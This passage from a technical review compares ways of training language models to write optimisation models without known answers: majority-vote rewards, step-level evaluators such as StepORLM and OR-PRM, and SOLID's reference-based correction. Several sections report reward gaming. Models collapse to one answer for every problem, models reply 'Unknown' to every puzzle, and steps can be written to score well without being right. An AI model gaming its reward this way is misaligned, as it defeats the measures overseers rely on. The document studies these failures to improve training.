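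| Rewards in the second stage | Average | ComplexLP |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.0 | 42.3 |
| Format | 66.5 | 46.9 |
| Valid code | 67.2 | 52.6 |
| Vote | 68.0 | 58.3 |
| Format and valid code | 67.8 | 55.0 |
| Format and vote | 68.5 | 51.7 |
| Valid code and vote | 69.7 | 67.8 |
| All three | 70.8 | 66.8 |

Rewards for format and valid code, neither of which depends on the answer, account for 1.8 of the 4.8 points gained, and the vote adds the other 3.0. The table also includes a test missing from SIRL's experiments, in which the only reward was for code that runs. This gained 1.2 points.

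These differences are uncertain. The order of the rows is plausible, but another set of runs could change it. ComplexLP alone accounts for about three of the 4.8 points, and in the main experiment its score had a standard deviation of 15 points across three training runs. The 70.8% in the last row is 3.1 points above the three-run average of 67.7%, a difference as large as the second stage's gain in the main experiment. One of the eight test sets has only 18 problems, so solving one more of them raises the average by 0.7 points.

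OR-R1's vote can also reward a wrong answer when a problem has no solution, because it ignores attempts that return no normal objective value. Suppose the golf course owns only 25 carts, so the right answer is "infeasible". If seven attempts reach this answer and one omits the limit and returns 29, then 29 wins with a single vote. The vote reward gives the wrong attempt an advantage of 2.65 and each correct attempt −0.38.

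### Training on the test questions

OR-R1's accuracy was measured on problems the model had already trained on. The training didn't use their answers, so this is a legitimate way to work through a fixed batch of problems, and a firm could do the same. But ORLM and LLMOPT weren't trained on the test questions, so the comparison favours OR-R1. A firm with a fixed batch could also skip this training and take the most common answer from several attempts, but Ding and colleagues don't report how that would compare.

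The result is weaker evidence about performance on new problems, though one experiment provides some. Accuracy was 66.0% when Ding and colleagues drew only ten training problems from each test set, and 69.1% when they drew 50. Using all the problems brought no further gain. Fifty from each set, or all 18 from the smallest, make up about 15% of the problems, but about 30% of the average score because every set counts equally. Most of that score therefore came from problems the model hadn't practised on. Those problems came from the same test sets as the training problems, however, so a test set that contributed no training problems would be a better check.

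### Collapse

When a model is rewarded for agreeing with the majority of its own attempts, the surest way to earn the reward is to give the same answer to every question. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Peek at the Answer*, observed this in three models of 1.7 to 7 billion parameters trained on 7,500 mathematics problems without answers. Under majority voting and similar rewards, accuracy often rose at first and then fell sharply. The number of different final answers per batch also fell, until a model gave the same answer to every problem in a batch, and even across batches. When training was extended to ten passes through the data, majority voting ended with high agreement and almost no correct answers.

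Such a state sustains itself, because once all the attempts in a group agree, every advantage is zero and the vote gives the model no signal to change. A modelling system could similarly settle on the trivial model without constraints. If every attempt at every problem used it, OR-R1's reward would give them all full marks. OR-R1 showed no sign of this, but its accuracy was still rising when training stopped for lack of computing resources, so the experiment doesn't show what longer training would do.

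Stopping training before it collapses is difficult without known answers. For the methods that collapsed, Ye and colleagues chose the saved version of the model that was most accurate on a validation set with known answers. Even with this help, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 41.4% on nine tests when trained by voting, compared with 43.9% when trained on known answers.

A milder loss can occur even while average accuracy rises. In one test-time experiment, training a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with voting raised its average single-attempt accuracy on five mathematics tests from 27.6% to 33.2%, but the share of problems with at least one correct answer in 4 to 16 attempts fell from 46.3% to 37.0%. The model became more reliable on some problems but stopped finding the answers to others.

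### Early lock-in

In *The Race Is Decided Early!*, Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026) studied how a model settles on one answer. They trained three models on 500 multiple-choice questions each, with ten options per question, and tracked the probability of every option. They counted a question as locked in once one option reached 95%. In the sets they continued training on for 300 steps, 1,792 questions locked in, and none later switched to another option.

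Chance plays a large part when two options start close together. If a few early groups happen to favour the runner-up, the reward strengthens it, it wins later votes more easily, and its lead grows. Hwang and colleagues derive an approximate probability that the runner-up wins:

P(Z > (g + b) / (s√η)).

Z is a standard normal variable, g is the logarithm of the ratio of the favourite's probability to the runner-up's, η is the effective size of the training steps, and s measures the noise in the votes. The shift b arises because the options share the model's parameters, so lowering the probability of a third option can also lower one of the top two more than the other. If b is 0 and g is half of s√η, the runner-up wins 31% of the time. Smaller steps make the initial favourite more likely to win, whether or not it is right. For one of the models, the favourite was wrong and the runner-up right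 on 113 of the 500 questions.

Calculations made before training predicted the winners better than a statistical model fitted to the outcomes, which strongly supports the theory. But each answer was a single letter with no reasoning before it, and Hwang and colleagues leave open whether long answers behave the same way. The theory may therefore not hold for optimisation modelling, where each answer is a model followed by a program.

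### Problems the model can rarely solve

Voting can't work if correct attempts are too rare to win. In *Mirage or Method?*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared rewards based on the vote with rewards based on known answers, using mathematics problems and SynLogic, a collection of synthetic logic puzzles. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Model and test | Before training | Vote | Known answers |
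|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH500 | 40.8 | 69.4 | 71.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, SynLogic | 1.5 | 2.8 | 42.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH500 | 32.5 | 37.7 | 38.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, SynLogic | 0.8 | 1.5 | 21.0 |

On mathematics, training with the vote worked nearly as well as training with known answers, but on the puzzles the models learned almost nothing from it. With a known answer, training can reward one correct attempt among eight wrong ones, whereas a vote penalises that attempt as soon as two others agree on a different answer. A model that starts at 1.5% accuracy needs those rare successes to learn from.

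The subject matters less than how well the model does before voting begins. Wu and colleagues also used TTRL on another set of logic problems, on which both models already did fairly well given several attempts. It raised Qwen's accuracy from 27.2% to 55.6% and Llama's from 60.4% to 83.6%. These results suggest that voting might help on the easier modelling problems but has little chance on OptMATH-Bench, where MIND's base model solved 3%. OR-R1 began its voting stage only after imitation had raised average accuracy to about 60%.

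Even when a model can judge its own work, training on those judgements often improves it less than training on known answers. Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, used puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. Gemma 3 4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, wrote several solutions to each puzzle and voted several times on whether each solution was correct. It was then trained to prefer solutions it had mostly judged correct over those it had mostly judged incorrect. One round of this training raised accuracy from 31.0% to 40.7%, while a round with known answers raised it to 46.6%. With a second stage on harder puzzles, the figures were 44.8% and 53.3%.

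The gap nearly closed in one case, where a 12-billion-parameter model that could also revise its solutions reached 52.8%, against 53.6% with known answers. The 4-billion-parameter model reached 53.3% when it judged its own work in the first stage and used known answers only in the second, the same score as with known answers throughout. This second result may be more useful in practice, because if it carried over to optimisation modelling, developers could save their known answers for the harder problems.

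### The case for wrong votes

Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, defend voting by looking at whole batches instead of single problems. One training step adds up the updates from hundreds of problems and applies the total to shared parameters. At practical batch sizes, a problem's own update accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem. A wrong vote therefore does little harm unless many wrong votes push the model in the same direction.

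They express the misdirected part of the vote's update, relative to the size of the correct update, as R, where

R² = ε × (s_e² / s_g²) × (1 + (εB − 1)ρ_e) / (1 + (B − 1)ρ_g).

B is the number of problems in the batch and ε is the share with a wrong vote. The typical size of one problem's error is s_e, and that of its correct update is s_g. The last two terms measure how far the errors (ρ_e) and the correct updates (ρ_g) point the same way from one problem to the next, with 0 for no common direction. Suppose 30% of votes are wrong, errors and correct updates are equally large, and ρ_g is 0.02, close to a value that Wilson and colleagues measured. R then takes these values:

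| | 256 problems | 2,560 problems |
|---|---|---|
| Errors have no common direction (ρ_e = 0) | 0.22 | 0.08 |
| Errors align as much as correct updates (ρ_e = 0.02) | 0.35 | 0.31 |

Larger batches remove unrelated errors, but R never falls below 0.3 in the second row.

To find out which row applies, Wilson and colleagues took five models' attempts at mathematics problems and computed the updates from the vote and from known answers on the same attempts. After correcting for the random choice of problems, the cosine of the angle between the two expected updates was between 0.997 and 1.013, where 1 means the same direction and anything above 1 is sampling error. The errors had hardly more of a common direction than the updates from a random reward.

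In another experiment, the pattern of errors mattered more than their number. Wilson and colleagues reversed about 20% of the correct rewards at random, and the expected update kept its direction. When they instead reversed the same share by choosing the longest correct responses and the shortest wrong ones, the cosine between the expected update and the correct one fell to 0.29. At 31%, it was −0.13, so the update pointed slightly away from the correct one.

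Training on majority votes can correct wrong majority answers. Before training, a 4-billion-parameter model's majority answer was wrong on 66 of 134 hard problems. After 20 steps of training on majority votes for other problems, its majority answer was correct on 13 of the 66, about three times as many as expected by chance. Voting on a problem can't supply an answer that the model rarely gives, so the improvement must have come from what the model learnt on the other problems.

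Rewards based on known answers still worked better. After the same 20 steps, accuracy on MATH-500, with each answer chosen by a vote among 64 attempts, had risen from 74.7% to 77.2% with the majority-vote reward and to 84.5% with known answers. The gap was much smaller for single attempts, whose accuracy rose by 23.7 points with the majority-vote reward and 26.2 points with known answers.

### Errors that cancel and errors that add up

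Most of these findings are compatible. Wilson and colleagues measured single updates early in training, on varied problems that the model could often solve. The collapses that Ye and colleagues describe came with longer training, and Hwang and colleagues trained repeatedly on the same questions. Wilson and colleagues expect voting to fail when the same misconception affects many problems, or when the model trains on the same problems until its errors accumulate. They found that errors already built up slightly faster over nine steps than unrelated errors would.

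Hwang and colleagues' results support the idea that questions influence each other during training, though not always helpfully. When 64 questions shared one set of parameters, training settled on the initially leading answer 68% of the time, compared with 83% when each question had its own training run. Questions that settled early pulled the others towards their own answers, which were partly random.

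Ye and colleagues attribute the failure of voting to biases in the model being trained, while Wilson and colleagues find almost no shared bias in the vote's errors. Both could be right if the bias grows during training, but the runs by Wilson and colleagues are too short to test this.

In optimisation modelling, attempts at one problem can agree on a mistake that doesn't recur across other problems. If most attempts at the golf-cart problem leave out the 60% rule, the vote on that problem is wrong, but the mistake may have little in common with a missing rest period in a staffing problem. Such errors could largely cancel in a large batch. But a habit of treating countable things as continuous can affect hundreds of problems in the same way. Where this mistake determines the majority answer, the errors add up, and a larger batch doesn't remove them.

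The outcome reward fixed variable types quickly in OMSO, probably because the same correction works on so many problems. A reward based on a vote could spread an error in the same way, because it reinforces whatever the model usually does. A model that usually fails to declare integer variables could stop declaring them altogether. Nobody seems to have measured how often a model's attempts repeat the same modelling error, so we can't assume that the results from mathematics carry over.

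### Proofs and masked answers

One repair is to reward the most common answer only if it can be formally proved. *JURY-RL* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) translates the problem and the winning answer into a statement for Lean, the proof checker, and a prover tries to prove it. If the prover succeeds, the attempts with that answer get the reward. Otherwise the method slightly penalises the winning answer and favours the remaining answers with more votes. In the golf-cart group, with five votes for 20 and three for 29, a failed proof of 20 would give the three correct attempts an advantage of 1.29 and the other five −0.77, the same as a reward based on the known answer.

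Over nine tests, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 43.9% with JURY-RL, the same as with known answers, and 41.4% with plain voting. When the method still rewarded the majority answer after a failed proof, the average fell to 34.2%. Of the answers the check accepted, 15.5% were wrong, because the translation into Lean can go wrong even if the proof is sound. This is a serious obstacle for optimisation modelling, where translating the text into a formal statement is the task itself. For example, if a model left out the 60% rule, a proof that 20 carts are optimal for that model would still succeed.

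Ye and colleagues found that during collapse the model changed far more in the few tokens of the final answer than in its reasoning. Their fix, OM-GRPO, still rewards agreement but blocks the most direct shortcut to it by masking the final answer, so that the update changes only the reasoning and formatting. It also replaces the all-or-nothing vote with a reward equal to each answer's share of support. To estimate that share, the model compares pairs of its own solutions and gives a short answer after each comparison.

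Training stayed stable for ten passes through the data but collapsed again without the mask. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 43.3%, between its results with plain voting and with known answers. In test-time training, the method beat voting by 1.4 to 4.2 points, depending on the model, on an average that combines single-attempt accuracy and pass@k.

In a modelling system, the solver produces the number, so there are no answer tokens of this kind to mask. The model would have to take the shortcut in the program instead, for instance by leaving out constraints until all its attempts agree. Masking the whole program would prevent this, but it would also stop the reward from directly improving the code.

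## Finding which step was wrong

Rewards based on a known answer or a vote score an attempt as a whole, so GRPO penalises the correct parts of a failed attempt along with the mistake. A process reward scores each step, so training could in principle avoid penalising the correct ones. For optimisation modelling, researchers have tried getting these step scores from a second language model that reviews the attempt, and from comparing the LP files that different attempts produce.

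### A reviewer trained alongside the modelling system

A process reward model is a language model trained to judge steps, usually by giving each one a score. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *StepORLM* that this suits optimisation modelling badly, because an error in a variable definition may only become apparent once the constraints and code are written. Their evaluator reads the complete attempt, reasons about it in words, then marks each step correct or incorrect with a short explanation.

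Training starts with imitation of 50,000 examples. GPT-4o writes problems and solutions in nine steps, from restating the problem, through defining the variables, objective and constraints, to writing the code. A program runs each solution, and GPT-4o revises those that fail. If a problem has several valid solutions, the procedure keeps the one with the best objective value. This is risky because leaving out a constraint can improve the objective value but never worsen it.

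The modelling system and the evaluator then go through three rounds together, on about 13,000 problems that the system did not solve in all of five attempts:

1. The system makes four attempts at each problem.
2. The solver's result marks each attempt as a success or a failure, and the evaluator marks its steps.
3. A program pairs up attempts and decides which of the two is better. The system learns to prefer that one.
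4. The evaluator trains on its own reviews, but only on those that agree with the solver's result.

In step 3, a successful attempt always beats a failed one, and the pair gets a weight of 1. If both succeeded or both failed, the attempt with the larger share of correct steps wins, and the weight is the difference between the shares. Here are four golf-cart attempts, as an evaluator that made no mistakes would mark them:

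| Attempt | Outcome | Correct steps |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Success | 9 of 9 |
| Misspelt solver command | Failure | 8 of 9 |
| 60% rule missing | Failure | 5 of 9 |
| Continuous variables | Failure | 5 of 9 |

The missing rule makes four steps wrong because the solution states the full model twice more after listing the constraints. The correct attempt beats each of the others with weight 1. The attempt with the misspelt command beats the two below it with weight 8/9 − 5/9 = 0.33, whereas a reward for code that runs would put these three in the opposite order. Attempts can still be paired this way when all of them fail, in which case a right-or-wrong score gives no signal.

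For each pair, training lowers the loss

−w × log σ(β × (log P(better) − log P(worse))),

where w is the weight, P is the probability that the system gives to the whole text of an attempt, σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)), and β is 0.1. This is a weighted form of direct preference optimisation, a method that learns from pairs instead of scores. The marks for single steps therefore never reach those steps. They shrink to one number per pair, and the update makes all of one attempt more likely and all of the other less likely. Any opening text that the two attempts share cancels out, but the misspelt command gains probability along with the sound formulation before it.

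### How much the evaluator adds

Zhou and colleagues report an average of 81.4% over seven test sets with a single attempt. Qwen3-8B, from which they started, averages 54.6%, and o3, a leading general model of 2025, averages 80.3%. They also retrained the system with one part changed at a time:

| Version | Average, % | ComplexLP, % |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 81.4 | 79.3 |
| Pairs without weights | 78.0 | 73.9 |
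| Evaluator never updated | 77.7 | 68.5 |
| No repeated rounds | 76.4 | 67.6 |
| No imitation at the start | 64.6 | 55.9 |

Imitating GPT-4o matters most. Updating the evaluator adds 3.7 points, so the quality of the reviews seems to matter too. But the table has no version without an evaluator, where the solver's result alone decides the pairs, so we can't tell how much the step marks add. A second experiment, with Llama 3 8B as the base model, has the same gap. Imitation raised the average from 16.1% to 69.4% and the three rounds raised it to 82.2%, but those rounds used both the step marks and the solver's result.

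The averages also depend on which problems Zhou and colleagues kept. Their model scored 59.5% on 42 of the 100 IndustryOR problems and 79.3% on 111 of the ComplexLP problems. *Beyond Verified Answers*, which shares three authors with that work, tested the released model on all 100 IndustryOR problems and 203 from ComplexLP, with the SIRL team's corrections. Single attempts were right 36.5% of the time on IndustryOR and 52.2% on ComplexLP.

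After training, the evaluator can also help choose among attempts. The system makes up to four attempts and submits the first in which the evaluator finds no fault, or the last if none passes. Zhou and colleagues compared this method with other ways of choosing, for both their own system and ORLM. The table gives averages in per cent.

| Method of choosing | StepORLM | ORLM |
|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 81.4 | 65.0 |
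| Majority vote | 83.5 | 65.9 |
| Running the code | 84.5 | 69.9 |
| Process reward model of the usual kind | 82.2 | 70.2 |
| Evaluator before the three rounds | 83.2 | 68.7 |
| Evaluator after the three rounds | 85.6 | 75.0 |

When choosing among StepORLM's own attempts, the evaluator beats running the code by only 1.1 points. It leads by 5.1 points on ORLM's attempts, even though it was never trained with ORLM, which is decent evidence that it has learnt something general about modelling errors.

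### Choosing an attempt and criticising one

Wang and colleagues trained OR-PRM, a 7-billion-parameter evaluator, on filtered step labels. They searched through many possible continuations of each solution and marked the first error in every failed path, which produced over 550,000 labelled steps. GPT-4o then judged the same steps, and they kept those on which the two labels agreed. GPT-4o also described each error and wrote a correction, and OR-PRM learnt to imitate these. Wang and colleagues did not use OR-PRM as a reward for a modelling system.

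Given eight attempts, OR-PRM picks the one with the most correct steps. This raised the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5's average score over six test sets by 12.5 points, from 48.8% to 61.3%. The other three models gained between 6.9 and 10.7 points.

These gains come from comparing OR-PRM's choice among eight attempts with a single attempt, so part of them is due to the extra attempts. A fairer baseline is a vote among the same eight attempts, which Wang and colleagues report for the 14-billion-parameter model on EasyLP and ComplexLP. Voting averaged 49.6% after they removed attempts that returned no value, and OR-PRM averaged 51.0%. On ComplexLP, at least one of the eight attempts was correct for 23.4% of the problems, and OR-PRM selected a correct one for 12.6%.

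OR-PRM did better as a critic than as a selector. As a critic, it comments on each step of the modelling system's formulation, and the system then uses those comments to write the code. The 14-billion-parameter model's single-attempt accuracy on ComplexLP rose from 3.6% to 27.0%, more than twice what selection among eight attempts achieved. GPT-4o's rose from 35.1% to 43.2%. The smaller model's gain may be somewhat inflated, because another table in the same work gives the untrained model 9.9% on ComplexLP instead of 3.6%. Still, it makes sense that criticism helped more, because a comment that names a missing constraint can lead to a new, correct attempt, while selection can only find one that already exists. However, much of OR-PRM's ability to identify such errors came from GPT-4o.

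### Can the evaluator find the error?

Labelling steps is a bigger problem than computing time. StepORLM's training took about 102 H100 GPU-hours, including 64 for the initial imitation. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Weakest Link Tells It All* that paying people to mark steps is prohibitively expensive, and that the common automatic substitute is unreliable. It generates many continuations from a given step and counts how often they reach the right answer. A capable model may recover from a wrong step, and a weak one may fail after a right one, so the count partly measures the later steps.

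Jia and colleagues tested evaluators on ProcessBench, where the task is to find the first error in a mathematical solution or recognise that there is none. The score combines accuracy on flawed and on correct solutions. Four 7-billion-parameter evaluators that relied on sampled continuations averaged between 27.8 and 38.1 out of 100.

Their own method needs only the final result of each solution. The evaluator gives every partial solution a probability p_t of containing an error, and training compares

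Σ w_t p_t, with w_t = e^(p_t/α) / Σ_j e^(p_j/α),

with whether the final answer was wrong. The weights favour the most suspicious points. If the four stages of an attempt get probabilities of 0.1, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.9, the plain average is 0.5, but with α = 1 the weighted sum is 0.65. A smaller α moves it closer to 0.9. The evaluator trained this way averaged 40.2 on ProcessBench, the best of the methods trained on outcomes but still a low score. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that evaluators trained on human step labels do better.

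The method assumes that a solution with the right answer contains no error, but an optimisation model can contain a mistake that doesn't change the answer for the given data. The method also assumes that everything after the first error is wrong, which fits a derivation better than a model whose constraints don't depend on each other. Someone still has to supply the final answers.

One of StepORLM's own examples shows a related weakness in its training. A tour guide has to visit five cities and return to the start at the lowest cost. A model for this problem needs a rule that prevents the solver from splitting the route into two separate loops. With the example's costs, the best single tour costs 158 and the cheapest pair of loops costs 161. The solver therefore returns 158 with or without the rule, so an outcome reward can't detect that the rule is missing.

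Zhou and colleagues use this problem to argue for judging the steps, and an evaluator that notices the missing rule would rank the complete model higher. However, the procedure then discards the evaluator's review, because the review marks the constraints as wrong while the solver's result counts as a success. A review that finds no fault stays in the training data, so over several rounds the evaluator could learn to approve wrong models that return the right value. The effect would be worse under the wording in the paper's appendix, which describes a success as any valid optimal solution and a failure as infeasibility or a syntax error, and so counts the golf-cart model without the 60% rule as a success.

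In another example, an attempt set out to prevent separate loops by writing a constraint for every group of cities, using only variables that indicate which roads the tour includes. It then left the constraints out of the code because listing them all seemed to require too much computation, although with five cities there are only 25 groups to list. The evaluator marked the definition of the variables as incorrect because extra variables would have allowed a version that is easier to program. Zhou and colleagues count this as a success for reading the whole attempt, but the variables were adequate and the mistake was in the code. The evaluator's advice may well produce more working programs, but it is a judgement about strategy, and training on it would discourage a correct formulation.

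Jia and colleagues also warn that reinforcement learning guided by a process reward model is open to reward hacking, since a system can learn to write steps that score well without being right. They mention training the evaluator and the system together as one possible solution. StepORLM does this and adds a stronger protection. It compares attempts by the solver's result first, so a failed attempt can't beat a successful one, however highly the evaluator rates it. This doesn't protect comparisons between attempts with the same outcome, because the evaluator alone decides those.

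### Adding a correct attempt to the group

If a worked solution exists, training can show it to the model without anyone marking the steps. *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (Liu, Dhole and colleagues, 2025) tried this on puzzles about the prices of dishes, each a chain of linear equations. Half of the puzzles lack one necessary equation, so the right answer is "Unknown". After GRPO with a reward based on the outcome, three models of 0.6 to 3 billion parameters got every unanswerable puzzle right and every answerable one wrong, evidently because they had learnt to reply "Unknown" to everything.

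Liu and colleagues then added a correct solution to each group of five attempts, as if the model had written it. Under a right-or-wrong reward, when all five attempts fail, the added solution gets an advantage of 2.24 and each failure gets −0.45, so even a problem the model fails every time gives some training signal. Accuracy rose from 50% to 60.6% for the smallest model, 99.3% for the middle one and 65.7% for the largest. Starting GRPO on easier puzzles instead, without added solutions, brought the largest model to 94.1% and the middle one to 97.1%, but left the smallest at 50%.

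A program could generate the worked solutions for these puzzles. For optimisation modelling, a person would have to formulate every training problem, as imitation also requires. SOLID, the method in *Beyond Verified Answers*, instead tries to get a reference from the attempts themselves.

### Taking the reference from the largest cluster

SOLID combines a majority-vote reward with a correction to particular sections of the attempts that disagree with the majority. It uses no stored answer and no separate evaluator in its updates. For each problem it goes through these steps:

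1. The modelling system makes 24 attempts, each in the same nine sections as StepORLM's.
2. Gurobi runs the programs. For each one that finishes with an optimum, SOLID records the objective value and the LP file.
3. SOLID groups values that lie within 0.000001 of each other. The largest cluster wins the vote.
4. Each attempt is scored for its format, for running properly and for belonging to the largest cluster. GRPO turns the total into an advantage.
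5. One LP file from the largest cluster becomes the reference.
6. SOLID compares the LP file of each dissenting attempt with the reference and notes which sections of the attempt correspond to the differences.
7. The system rescores its own text in those sections, with the reference in view. This adjusts the advantage of each token there.

Suppose that the largest cluster of golf-cart attempts returns 29. The reference could then be this file:

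```
Minimize
 x + y
Subject To
 4 x + y >= 80
 2 x - 3 y <= 0
General
 x y
End
```

A dissenting attempt that leaves out the 60% rule returns 20 and produces this one:

```
Minimize
 x + y
Subject To
 4 x + y >= 80
General
 x y
End
```

The comparison ignores the names of variables and the order of the lines. It finds the same objective in both files, but one constraint fewer in the second. Other faults lead to other differences:

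| Dissenting attempt | Variables section | Objective section | Constraints section | Code section |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% rule missing | Differs | Same | Differs | Differs |
| Ratio misread | Differs | Same | Differs | Differs |
| Continuous variables | Differs | Same | Same | Differs |
| Crash, no LP file | – | – | – | Corrected |

The first two rows are not fully precise because they mark the variables section even though both attempts declare their variables correctly. SOLID's description of a variable includes its coefficients in the constraints, so a fault in a constraint also marks that section. The fourth column compares the whole file, so it differs whenever anything else does. SOLID also never corrects the two sections that restate the complete model, although both repeat the mistake.

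### Rescoring the same text

Distillation trains one language model to match the probabilities that another gives to each token. In self-distillation, both are the same model, but one copy has extra information in its prompt. In SOLID, this information is the majority's value and the reference LP file. With this prompt, that copy calculates how likely each token in the dissenting attempt is, without writing a new attempt.

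This can penalise an omission, which is hard to do in any other way. The attempt without the 60% rule ends its list of constraints after the one on guests. Given the reference, ending the list there should become less likely, because another constraint should follow. The line 4x + y ≥ 80 should become more likely, because the reference contains it.

Let p be a token's probability without the reference, q its probability with it, and A the attempt's advantage. At the start of an update, the token's advantage becomes

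A + β(q/p − 1)

in the sections that SOLID corrects, and remains A everywhere else. A token that the reference supports can therefore escape the penalty on the attempt as a whole.

SOLID limits the correction to certain sections because seeing the reference also changes parts of the model's output that have nothing to do with the error. A model that can see a finished LP file may use different variable names, skip the derivation or just copy the file. When the developers used self-distillation alone, on the entire response, accuracy on IndustryOR rose at first and then fell. It fell even when the reference was correct, though less sharply.

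The correction is puzzlingly small. SOLID sets β to 0.001. If three attempts in a group of eight vote for 29 and only the vote counts, each dissenting attempt has an advantage of −0.775. A token in one of those attempts then gets −0.766 if the reference makes it ten times more likely, and −0.776 if the reference rules it out completely. The reference would have to make a token about 776 times more likely to turn the penalty into a reward. The correction grows if SOLID averages it over fewer tokens than the main reward, as the paper allows, but even a tenfold increase would leave the threshold at a factor of 78. The formula therefore suggests that most tokens in a dissenting attempt keep nearly the same penalty as before, with a few large exceptions.

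### Results and the evidence for localising

The developers trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct with the vote alone and with the vote plus different forms of correction. Each cell gives the percentage accuracy of a majority vote among 64 attempts, followed by that of single attempts.

| Training | OptMATH-Bench | ComplexLP | IndustryOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.70 / 14.16 | 35.47 / 25.00 | 52.00 / 41.56 |
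| Vote alone | 30.12 / 19.01 | 33.50 / 27.56 | 53.00 / 43.84 |
| Vote, whole response corrected | 39.76 / 21.20 | 33.99 / 31.47 | 54.00 / 43.42 |
| Vote, random sections corrected | 30.12 / 18.52 | 33.00 / 30.70 | 55.00 / 46.28 |
| SOLID, main results | 39.76 / 24.25 | 33.00 / 29.51 | 53.00 / 43.92 |
| SOLID, comparison of corrections | 39.76 / 24.25 | 35.96 / 31.02 | 53.00 / 45.13 |

SOLID helped most on OptMATH-Bench, where its majority answer was right on 66 of 166 problems, compared with 50 after training with the vote alone. On IndustryOR, it did almost no better than the vote alone. The training problems came from OptMATH's training set, so the method may help most on problems that resemble those used in training.

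The last two rows should be identical on all three test sets, but they agree only on OptMATH-Bench and on IndustryOR's majority accuracy. The paper does not explain the difference. On ComplexLP, SOLID's majority accuracy is either slightly below that of the vote alone or 2.5 points above it, depending on which row is used.

The evidence for correcting particular sections is weaker than the evidence that correction helps at all. Correcting the whole response gave the same majority accuracy as SOLID on OptMATH-Bench, and correcting random sections gave the best results on IndustryOR. Averaged over the three test sets, single-attempt accuracy was 32.0% with the whole response corrected and either 32.6% or 33.5% with SOLID, depending on which of SOLID's two sets of figures is used. SOLID's clearest advantage is a three-point gain in single-attempt accuracy on OptMATH-Bench.

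SOLID also improved little on the vote alone on that test set when training started from StepORLM. Training with the vote alone raised majority accuracy from 17.47% to 30.72%, and training with SOLID raised it to 31.33%. SOLID helped more on ComplexLP, where 66.43% of single attempts were right, compared with 61.22% after training with the vote alone.

### How good the reference has to be

Another experiment tested Qwen3-4B on IndustryOR without any training, with different LP files in its prompt as references. With no reference, the model's majority answer was right on 52% of the problems. A correct reference raised this to 63%, so the model can use good information. With a reference from the majority, the figure was 51%, and with a random one it was 52%.

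The majority reference raised single-attempt accuracy slightly, from 41.56% to 43.11%, but the share of problems with at least one correct answer in four attempts fell from 55.11% to 50.98%. The model seems to have moved towards the majority's answer whether or not that answer was right.

In training, a mistake in the vote also carries over to the correction. If most golf-cart attempts leave out the 60% rule, the second LP file above becomes the reference. The vote then penalises the correct attempts. SOLID still finds exactly where they differ from the reference, but it rescores their constraints against a file that lacks the rule. The developers hope that the vote will improve the model enough to produce better references as training goes on. They suggest looking for a better way to combine the attempts in future work.

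The developers used known answers to choose the training problems. They had Qwen3-8B attempt each candidate problem five times and kept 50,000 problems that it solved between one and three times. This removed problems that were too easy and those the model never solved, where a vote would have been most likely to reward an error. A team without answers could select problems on which the attempts disagree, but disagreement doesn't show that any attempt is right. The developers did not test SOLID on problems chosen that way.
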